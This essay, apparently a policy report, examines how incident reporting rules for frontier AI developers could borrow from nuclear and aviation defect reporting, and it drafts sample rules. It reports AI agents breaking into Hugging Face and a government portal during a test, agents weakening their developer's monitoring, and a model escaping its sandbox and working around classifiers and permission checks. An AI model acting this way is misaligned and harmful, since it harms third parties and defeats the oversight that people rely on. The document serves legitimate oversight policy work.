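Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had not supported until after the governor signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That description closely matches the Hugging Face breach but poorly matches the two cases of 20 October, in which agents weakened OpenAI's own safeguards. The legislature was in the last days of its session, and Politico thought it unclear whether the amendment could pass in time.

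KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September three state legislators who had worked on AI safety bills, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack, and that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. The attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so his investigation may produce the first official view on whether the deception category covered the breach.

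New York opened a portal on 10 November where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when its law takes effect. The law uses the same four categories, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach in 2027 would raise the same argument there about whether the agents had deceived their developer.

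## What would count as a reportable finding in an unreleased model

Most of what a developer learns about an unreleased model comes from tests in which nothing goes wrong. If a test shows that the model can help with a dangerous task, that result is not a critical safety incident, so the state laws do not require the company to report it. The nuclear and aviation rules do cover faults that have not yet hurt anybody, but neither set of rules fits an unreleased model.

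### Nothing to deviate from

If testers discover that a model can plan the production of a nerve agent, the nuclear rule's duty to evaluate does not apply, because no contract or approved design states how much chemistry the model should know and so the discovery is not a deviation. Developers' written descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as the constitution whose values Anthropic trains its models towards, do not solve this problem. A model can behave exactly as its developer wants and still have an ability that would be disastrous if somebody removed its safeguards.

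The nuclear rule recognizes a few defects that involve no deviation, such as a condition that could contribute to exceeding a safety limit in a plant's licence. A limit on a dangerous capability could work in much the same way, except that the NRC approves a plant's limits and no authority approves limits for an unreleased model.

The aviation rule doesn't depend on a specification, because it lists the dangerous occurrences that are reportable. The FAA could write that list in 1970 because decades of accidents had shown how aircraft fail. A list for AI would have to be based on a few years' experience with models that developers replace every few months.

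A rule for AI developers therefore needs something else to compare a finding with. The most likely candidates are the capability thresholds developers set for themselves, the safeguards they rely on, and the instructions and limits they give a model.

### Crossing the developer's own threshold

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that commits them to test their models and add protections to dangerous ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with such policies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds of this kind. The EU's code of practice calls for measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A regulator could therefore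 require a report whenever a company decides that a model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds.

The weakness is that AI developers set their own thresholds, whereas in the nuclear industry the buyer writes the contract that a part has to meet. The thresholds vary, so the same model could be reportable at one company but not at another. In the policies that METR compared, OpenAI asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asked whether a model adds to the expected harm at severe scale. Microsoft also counted meaningful help to an expert with a new threat.

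A company can also change the wording of its thresholds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a team would need to develop new ones.

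The CB-2 threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic called its change to the threshold a clarification, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it did not cross CB-2. That description sounds very like the old threshold, though the old text may have had other conditions that Mythos 5 did not meet. Anthropic also had a decent reason to replace "significantly help", which is vague. But if the threshold had been a legal trigger, the company would have rewritten its own legal duty. A law that relied on company thresholds would have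 to require companies to report changes to them and give the regulator the power to keep applying the old version.

The word "determines" in the aviation rule poses a smaller problem. Anthropic explains that once it has protections in place for a threshold, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This is sensible, since it applies the protections anyway. But a reporting duty that began only when the company determined that a model had crossed the threshold might never begin. The duty should begin when the company decides to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

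### Failure of a safeguard

A safeguard comes with a specification because someone designed it for a purpose. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block attempts to get weapons help from its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that CB-1 describes.

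Anthropic later used a model to search every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all from the company's own staff or from exercises in which testers deliberately sought harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk.

Under a rule like the nuclear one, Anthropic could not have used that result as a reason not to report the gap, because the duty to report would have depended on what could have happened. Anthropic thought that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. The construction rules for nuclear plants are an even closer match because they make a significant breakdown in quality assurance reportable whether or not it produced a defect. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, more than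 three months after closing it, in a risk report that its own policy commits it to publish.

The facts under this trigger are usually plain, such as whether a classifier ran. But it misses cases in which the developer turns its safeguards off on purpose, as OpenAI did with its hacking filters for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. It also gives the government no information about what a model can do. And a company can report only the failures of safeguards it knows it is relying on. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

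### Conduct the developer did not authorize

A model that leaves its test environment comes closest to a deviation, because the developer's instructions and sandbox provide a standard to compare its conduct with. While testing Mythos 5.1, an outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and included it in the system card for transparency. Through its own monitoring, the company also found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, generally to finish a user's task.

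Instructions make a poor legal standard because people write them loosely. It is debatable, for example, whether the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring had disobeyed. A rule based on whether the model had crossed a technical boundary, such as getting into an account it had no permission to use, would work better. Under that rule, it would not matter whether the model had deceived anyone, the question that makes California's law so hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach.

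A company that sets few limits will have few breaches to report, and it cannot report breaches it has not noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes break-ins that the company found only by reviewing old test records. A duty to report would therefore need to come with duties to set basic limits and check the logs.

### What researchers have proposed

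*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes reporting capabilities themselves when they can serve both harm and defence. It starts from the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, which covered powerful hacking, evading human control through deception, and helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction. The paper adds social engineering and autonomy, and suggests that a model's inclination to cause extreme harm may also be worth reporting.

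One proposed example of a reportable finding is a hacking ability that a developer discovers before release, which the government and the company then use to strengthen critical infrastructure. Nuclear and aviation reports have no real equivalent, because a defect such as a cracked valve has no use. Being able to use the finding for defense gives a developer a better reason to report than fear of a penalty, and gives the government a reason to want the report early.

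O'Brien and colleagues interviewed experts, many of whom said independently that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. The researchers expect this vagueness to lead companies worried about liability to report too much, and companies worried that a report might fall outside any legal protection to report too little.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, proposes that developers report far more: the results of safety evaluations, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and the methods they use to reduce risk. Only governments would also receive details of current and upcoming training runs. This avoids setting a threshold for seriousness, but it leaves the regulator to pick out the serious findings. The paper's list of dangerous capabilities includes indications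 that a model can engage in long-term planning. By late 2026 that would describe every leading model, which shows how quickly a broad category can become uninformative.

In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which studies the risks of AI models, deals most directly with the missing specification. Ortega would have a developer write a "national security case", a structured argument that a model is safe to deploy. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technical user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakens a claim would then be an incident. The developer's own argument becomes the specification, and the company does not have to decide whether the event is dangerous overall.

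Some developers already write arguments that would suit this test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a numbered series of claims about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without detection. On 1 September Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 showed somewhat stronger covert capabilities than its earlier models, though not enough to change its assessment of the risk. Under Ortega's definition the finding would probably still be reportable, because it weakens the claim. However, a company can avoid having to report findings by claiming little, or by making claims so general that no single event could weaken them.

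Arnold and Llerena would ask what information is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risk. Their candidates are unexpected findings, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They think loss of control and deception should be enough to require a report, but not necessary. An agency with rulemaking power could stop requiring reports of a type of event once people understood it well.

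O'Brien and colleagues want tighter definitions, while Arnold and Llerena distrust a fixed list of difficult concepts. The Hugging Face breach is good evidence for Arnold and Llerena, since it did not clearly fit any of the four categories legislators had defined. But their test requires a company to guess what would surprise the government, and a company that has watched an ability grow over six months may no longer find it surprising, just as broken MD-11 bearings did not surprise Boeing's engineers.

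### Two draft rules

A rule modelled on the nuclear "substantial safety hazard" might read:

> A developer must report any finding it has recorded about a model, released or not, that could create a substantial safety hazard. A substantial safety hazard is a major reduction in the public's protection against mass casualties, serious damage to essential services, or a model acting outside its developer's control. The developer must judge the finding as if any one of its safeguards had failed.

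The last sentence adapts the NRC's test for lost redundancy, which is based on what one further failure would do. AI developers also rely on layers, such as classifiers, checks on customers and the security of the model's weights, and the classifier gap shows that a layer can be missing for a year without anyone noticing.

A rule modelled on the aviation list might read:

> A developer must report each of the following, whether or not it considers the matter dangerous:
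>
> 1. The developer treats a model as having reached a capability threshold in its safety framework, or cannot rule out that the model has.
> 2. The developer changes the wording of a threshold.
> 3. A safeguard that the developer's safety framework relies on stops working for any group of users.
> 4. A model gets into a network, account or set of data that the developer did not authorize it to use.
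> 5. A model disables, evades or falsifies monitoring, logs or permission checks.
> 6. Someone copies a model's weights without permission, or the model copies them itself.

Anthropic's 2026 decisions about biological weapons are a fair test because nothing had gone wrong and the evidence was mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model.

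Opus 5.5 is reportable under item 1 of the closed list, with little room for dispute. But the report would not be very useful, because Anthropic had treated earlier models in the same way. A better rule would require a full report the first time a company's models reach a threshold and a short notice for each later model.

The general wording gives a less certain answer. If the classifiers failed, a model that could significantly help a science graduate make a known weapon would seem to be a substantial hazard. Anthropic might reply that it treats its models this way only out of caution, and it does say that it is difficult to know with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. The word "could" in the draft probably covers that uncertainty. "Major reduction" is harder to apply because it needs a baseline. A nuclear plant has a licensed level of safety, but a model has no obvious equivalent.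 Opus 5.5 reduces protection a good deal compared with a world without such models, but hardly at all compared with Mythos 5.1. If each model only has to be about as safe as the last, many small reductions could add up to a very dangerous model without a single report.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, is a harder case for both drafts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the model's system card. In two biology exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2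 did not cross CB-2.

Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents closely, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Neither draft would produce an answer. The closed list would not require a report about CB-2, since Anthropic had ruled it out, though it might have required one in June, when Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. The general wording does better here, because Anthropic's own statement about what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards describes a substantial hazard, whether or not the model meets the CB-2 threshold. But that depends on the company applying the wording honestly, and the history of the nuclear rule gives little reason to expect that.

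When judgements are this close, the trigger for reporting may matter less than a duty to keep records. If AI developers had to record their decisions not to report, as nuclear suppliers do, an inspector could read the CB-2 file and ask Mowshowitz's question.

The incidents are easier to classify. The closed list would have required OpenAI to report in late May, when a team first saw its agents on the internet. Under the general wording, a report at that point would have depended on somebody recognizing the hazard six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The list also covers the two cases of weakened monitoring, which OpenAI could have avoided reporting under the general wording by concluding that its agents were merely too persistent.

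The list is the better rule for these cases, and it is easier to enforce, but it would miss anything its drafters had not thought of. A sensible law would use the list as a minimum, let a regulator add to it, and keep the general wording for everything else.

### When the duty should begin

Nuclear and aviation reporting rules mostly begin to apply when a product leaves its maker. An AI model has no single moment of delivery, and the government would receive different information depending on when the duty to report began.

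| Starting point | What the government would learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | That a company is building a large model | The company has no findings yet |
| First test | Dangerous abilities and escapes, often well before release | Results are preliminary, and companies that test more report more |
| Ordinary work by the company's staff | Hazards in models the company relies on, including ones it never releases | The company decides when testing ends and ordinary work begins |
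| Release | Much of what careful companies publish anyway | Too late to prepare, and some models never reach it |

Ortega's regime begins at release, though a footnote allows that developers could in principle write national security cases earlier, to cover models they use only in-house. Starting at release gives a clear date, but it would have missed the model Anthropic calls Model 2. The company told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it regularly trains experimental versions it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Anthropic's staff were using it heavily. The Next Web adds that it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release.

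Even if a developer does release a model, reporting a finding only at release is late. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and concluded that it was a substantial step above the previous model on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic released the model 47 days later. An agency told on 23 September could have used that time to prepare. This finding concerned the model's skill at AI research, but a finding about weapons or hacking could come just as early.

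For an unreleased model, the closest equivalent to delivery is the start of ordinary work inside the company, when people who did not build the model begin to depend on it. Anthropic already lists a review process before internal deployment, and in February 2026 it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version of Mythos Preview before letting its staff use it. A company could add a report to such a review with little extra work.

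The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and the agents' first suspicious messages appeared in training. Arnold and Llerena cite this case to argue that the law should cover nonpublic models instead of waiting for deployment. They are right about conduct, because a model in training may already be running programs on a network. Breached boundaries and failed safeguards should therefore be reportable as soon as a developer lets a model act, including during training.

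Capability findings need not be reported immediately, because an alarming early score may turn out to be a fluke. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training and bases its final decision on the version it means to release, together with the trend. The duty to report could begin when the developer completes an evaluation or when its staff start using the model for ordinary work, whichever comes first. The second condition would stop a company from using a model for months while it puts off the tests.

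The duty to report should continue even if the company scraps the model. Scrapping a bad batch of valves removes the hazard, but a developer that deletes a dangerous model still knows how to make another, and its competitors may be a few months behind.

### Whether the tests are good enough

Developers could fairly object that evaluations are too unreliable to create legal duties, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 support that objection. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero. It scored 0.58 on a virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221, yet the company does not consider it a substitute for experts. Anthropic intends to drop another test, which measures whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' screening, because it doubts that the results show whether the DNA would work. Scores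 can also be too low, since even the version without safeguards sometimes refused dangerous biology tasks or did them badly.

People rely on judgement where evaluations fall short. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on the model's failures in exercises with people. Mowshowitz calls these decisions "a function of vibes". O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the gap in evaluation but do not try to close it. They assume that evaluation techniques exist and will improve.

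A defect report only has to convey that a hazard may exist, so the objection is weaker than it would be if a report were a verdict and had the consequences of one. Anthropic already acts on the same evidence, to its own disadvantage, by restricting what its customers can do in biology. If that evidence justifies turning away legitimate researchers, it also justifies a letter to a regulator.

Developers need a way to report uncertain results, and the nuclear rule's interim report provides one. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could plan and run a simulated influence campaign. The score fell within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those were good reasons, and under a rule that requires a report only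 when a company can "determine" something, Anthropic would have nothing to report. Under an interim-report rule, it would have to tell the regulator that the result was unresolved and when it expected to resolve it.

A legal duty could still make the tests worse, because it gives companies a reason to choose easier thresholds or run fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments to prevent this. They also favour periodic reports on nonpublic models, citing an argument by evaluators such as METR that a regular schedule removes the pressure to rush assessments before a release. Probably the strongest argument for combining defect reports with regular ones is that a company that has to report every few months anyway gains less by not looking for defects.

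### Whether the regulator would drown

Items 4 and 5 of the closed list are open to the complaint the FAA heard in 1970 about reporting every failed rivet. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around its controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions (single model responses) it monitored. At a rate just below that, a company monitoring 100 million completions would still find nearly 10,000 cases, most of them trivial. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the US system for reports of child sexual abuse material, as an example of the trouble over-reporting can cause.

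The nuclear rule has covered thousands of organizations, while METR found only 12 AI developers with published safety frameworks. A regulator overseeing a dozen or two companies could read many reports from each. Capability findings would be rare, because a company has few thresholds and only a handful of new models a year.

Minor breaches could go into a regular summary with a count of each type and a few examples. A developer would report separately only if a model reached a system outside the company, defeated a safeguard named in the framework, or did something the company had not seen before. Arnold and Llerena would allow companies to combine and anonymize reports. They think a law can cover more kinds of event if each report takes little effort.

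Summary reporting still lets the company decide which breaches are minor. In its 2007 notice about the MD-11 bearing, Boeing told the FAA that the problem was "not a safety issue" but left out the cracked lug. An AI company's summary would need to give the facts of each type of breach, such as which control failed and what the model accessed, so that the regulator could disagree with the company's judgment.

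## Deadlines, recipients, protections and penalties

Besides defining what developers must report, a reporting rule needs to specify who reports, how quickly and to whom, and what happens to a company that doesn't report. The AI entries in this table come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act; Illinois's *SB0315*; and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

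| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Is the report public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rule | Directors and responsible officers of licensees and suppliers | An officer learns of a defect, after an evaluation of up to 60 days or longer with an interim report | 2 days for first notice, 30 days for the written report | NRC | Usually, though the NRC can withhold some commercial details | Civil penalty, which officers owe personally if they knew; wilful violations can be crimes |
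| Aviation rule | Holders of a type certificate or certain parts approvals | The company determines that a fault is reportable | 24 hours | FAA | The rule does not require publication | The FAA's general civil penalties |
| SB 53, California | Frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
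| SB 315, Illinois | Frontier developers | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Awareness, or reasonable suspicion, that a model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The code does not require publication | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

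All three states cut the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to whichever authority can respond, such as the police. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense because the breach may still be going on.

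Illinois requires developers to register from 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect, and to publish safety frameworks from January 2028. The Illinois law gives no separate date for incident reports, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists them among the duties that begin in 2028.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the company's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August 2026. If each regime had covered it, the deadlines would have fallen on 15 August in New York and Illinois, 17 August in the EU and 27 August in California. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September.

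### Who signs

The nuclear rule is the only one in the table that makes individuals responsible for reporting. The state laws put the duty on the developer, which in practice means the company. New York and Illinois require large developers to name three contact people, but those people only have to answer the state's inquiries.

A personal duty is useful mainly because it forces a company to build a route from the people who find hazards to someone who must act on them. OpenAI had no reliable route when one of its teams saw agents on the internet in May 2026. SB 53 requires a similar route for staff complaints. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, whereas the nuclear rule allows five working days. A quarter is about twice the time between OpenAI first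 seeing its agents online and their attack on Hugging Face.

Personal liability can also backfire, because an officer who is liable only for what they know has a reason to avoid learning more. The FAA's proposed disclosure rule of 2024 addresses this problem for companies: it would treat a company as knowing whatever any current manager or certification employee knew. An AI law could hold the company responsible for what its testers knew, and hold a named officer responsible for reports that reached the officer and for having a procedure to deliver them.

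That officer should have the authority to stop a model's internal use, because a head of safety who can only give advice would be legally responsible for other people's decisions.

### When the clock starts

California's law has a milder form of the aviation rule's weakness, which is that the company decides when the reporting period starts. A company has 15 days to report after "discovering" a critical safety incident, but the law doesn't limit how long it can investigate before that.

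New York nearly copied California's reporting rules. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report on a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. Illinois also adopted the "reasonable belief" standard.

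New York's reasonable-belief test is better because it requires less certainty, and a company can't delay its report by refusing to reach a conclusion. But the company must reasonably believe that a *critical safety incident* has occurred, so it still has to apply the whole definition. In July 2026, OpenAI had every reason to believe that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it could still have argued that it had no reason to believe the break-in amounted to deception showing a materially increased catastrophic risk.

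The EU code starts from a simpler fact, the model's involvement in the incident. The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response, as far as the company knows them, and the company must record anything missing. Root cause analysis can come later. The company must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines improve on the nuclear rule's interim report, which lets the supplier choose the completion date.

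The time limit for evaluating a finding about an unreleased model should start when somebody at the company records the finding, as in the nuclear rule, or when the staff responsible for testing have the facts, if that is earlier. Without the second condition, a company could gain time by recording findings late. But the nuclear rule's 60 days would be too long. METR recorded its observations of an early Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, so a 60-day evaluation would have ended on 22 November, 13 days after Anthropic released the model.

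A breached boundary or failed safeguard is usually clear, so 72 hours seems enough for a short notice. A capability result needs more interpretation, so 15 days might be reasonable, with an interim report if the testers are still unsure. These numbers are guesses, though existing laws show that legislators consider such periods workable.

Arnold and Llerena think that only a small subset of the most severe incidents needs a rapid response, and that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow slower reporting so that companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. They suggest sending a simple notice first where a full report would get in the way. Their concern about diverting effort is sound, but for five days after its announcement, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. A victim in that position needs at least the simple notice quickly.

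### Where the report goes

NRC staff can use a defect report because they understand reactors, know which plants exist and can send a bulletin to all of them. The states have assigned AI developers' reports to two emergency agencies and a financial regulator. These agencies can hire experts, but they start out knowing less about AI than the NRC knows about reactors.

The recipients will also get little information. All three laws ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a "short and plain statement" describing it. California's form must also record whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may file an amended report later, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand one. Arnold and Llerena list what they would still want to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents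 had been given, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before. Under the nuclear rule, the NRC could ask for this kind of detail.

New York can improve its requirements more easily because its new office can write rules, including rules that require more information after an incident. California instead has its Department of Technology recommend changes to the law's definitions of covered models and developers each year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's office also recovers its running costs from the large developers it oversees, and Illinois will charge large developers fees in the same way.

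A report is most useful if it reaches someone who can act on it. Arnold and Llerena complain that some states restrict the sharing of developers' internal-use assessments. The texts support this for California and Illinois, where officials may pass incident reports to the federal government but the sharing provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. Both states let only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries. The summaries can cover unreleased models, so California and Illinois have restricted the document that a federal security agency would probably most want to read.

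Arnold and Llerena think the federal government will often be the central actor on national security risks, because states lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. They are probably right, but the federal government has so far concentrated on getting access to models shortly before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Access is better than a report in one respect, because officials can run their own tests. But a framework tied to release would miss models that developers never intend to release, such as OpenAI's prototype or Anthropic's Model 2. Because the framework is voluntary, a company with bad results could also decline to take part.

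Each of the state laws lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards for incident reporting, and a developer can then comply by meeting the federal standard. New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits.

Since a guidance document is enough, even a voluntary federal scheme could qualify if it stated adequate reporting standards. It would then become binding on any developer that opted in, because breaking the federal standard would violate state law.

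Congress could also remove the state duties. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would override some state laws, although the company said it would rewrite that wording. If a federal law replaced the state duties without creating an equivalent, the United States would get less information than it is due to receive in 2027. American officials might then have to get some of that information, even about American companies' models, from the EU. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement.

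### What stays confidential

All three state laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, but each state must publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few developers, these reports may contain very little, since any useful detail could identify the company.

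Developers have a serious reason for wanting secrecy, but secrecy can keep important evidence from the public. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR non-public data so that it could judge how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

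This was a fairly good arrangement. If the evidence would help competitors build more powerful models faster, publishing it could make everyone less safe. Readers could also see where the gaps were. But they still had to trust METR's account of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

The same episode shows why a regulator needs the full version. METR also saw a private copy of Anthropic's August risk report. According to the public copy, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private copy gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private copy that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by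 a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was accurate, and a regulator would struggle to call it misleading, but a reader of the private copy would have been less sure that the company was below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold. That would have been enough to require a report under a rule that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out having crossed a threshold.

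METR had this access because Anthropic agreed to give it. A regulator would need legal authority to get it, and the existing laws are weak here. They let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted versions for five years, but they do not explicitly give the state the right to read those versions.

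Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit by an independent firm from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier print of the bill, gives the auditor access to unredacted material, though the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes. The state has a right only to the auditor's report "with redactions", so a private firm paid by the developer will be entitled to see more than the government.

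The NRC's practice is a better model. A nuclear supplier sends the agency the whole report, and the agency decides what to withhold from the public. An AI regulator would need to withhold more, because an attacker could learn where to look from a description of a missing safeguard. It would also need the power to warn particular companies, as Arnold and Llerena propose for software flaws that affect many firms at once. Private warnings can achieve much of what the NRC achieves by publishing defect reports.

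### What silence costs

The state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalty clauses apply only to *large* developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company a state can fine.

A bigger weakness of the state AI laws is that the penalty does not clearly grow the longer a violation lasts. The laws cap the penalty per violation and do not count each day as a new violation. New York and Illinois charge by the day only when a large developer fails to file a statement of who owns it, and that penalty is $1,000 a day. Congress fixed this weakness for nuclear power in 1980, when it removed the cap on total penalties within 30 days that had protected Babcock & Wilcox.

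Europe's maximum is far higher, but the company must have broken the AI Act itself, since the code is voluntary.

In the nuclear and aviation cases, the size of the maximum penalty mattered less than whether the regulator was willing to impose it. The FAA could have fined Boeing millions of dollars over the 737 MAX alert but did not. A sensible penalty for AI developers would increase each day after a missed deadline. Aircraft certification law partly does this by requiring the FAA to consider how long a company knew before it disclosed. The penalty should also be modest enough that a regulator would use it.

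### The incentive not to look

A reporting duty that begins when a developer finds a problem gives developers a reason to test less. A developer that runs 50 dangerous-capability tests may have to file several reports, answer a regulator's questions and perhaps delay a release, while a competitor that runs five has nothing to report and looks safer. Developers also use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a company that tests less to avoid reporting may release a more dangerous model without knowing it. If that happened often, the public would be worse off than with no reporting duty at all.

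Nuclear suppliers and aircraft manufacturers face the same temptation not to look for defects, but other rules already require them to look. A nuclear supplier has to run a quality assurance programme, and the FAA will not certify an airliner until the manufacturer has analysed how its systems can fail. An AI developer can mostly decide for itself what to test. There are five plausible replies to the objection, and experience in nuclear power and aviation supports them to different degrees.

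The most direct reply is to require a minimum set of tests. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction. A large developer must publish how it assesses dangerous capabilities and can be fined for not following its own framework. A company that skipped a biology test it had promised would break the law, but a company that promised little could skip the test legally. Experience in aviation strongly supports requiring tests. Certification makes manufacturers study failures they would rather ignore, and the MD-11's inspection schedule shows what happens when the required checks are too weak. Thermo-Lag's maker wrote the test reports itself, which shows why somebody independent has to see some of the tests.

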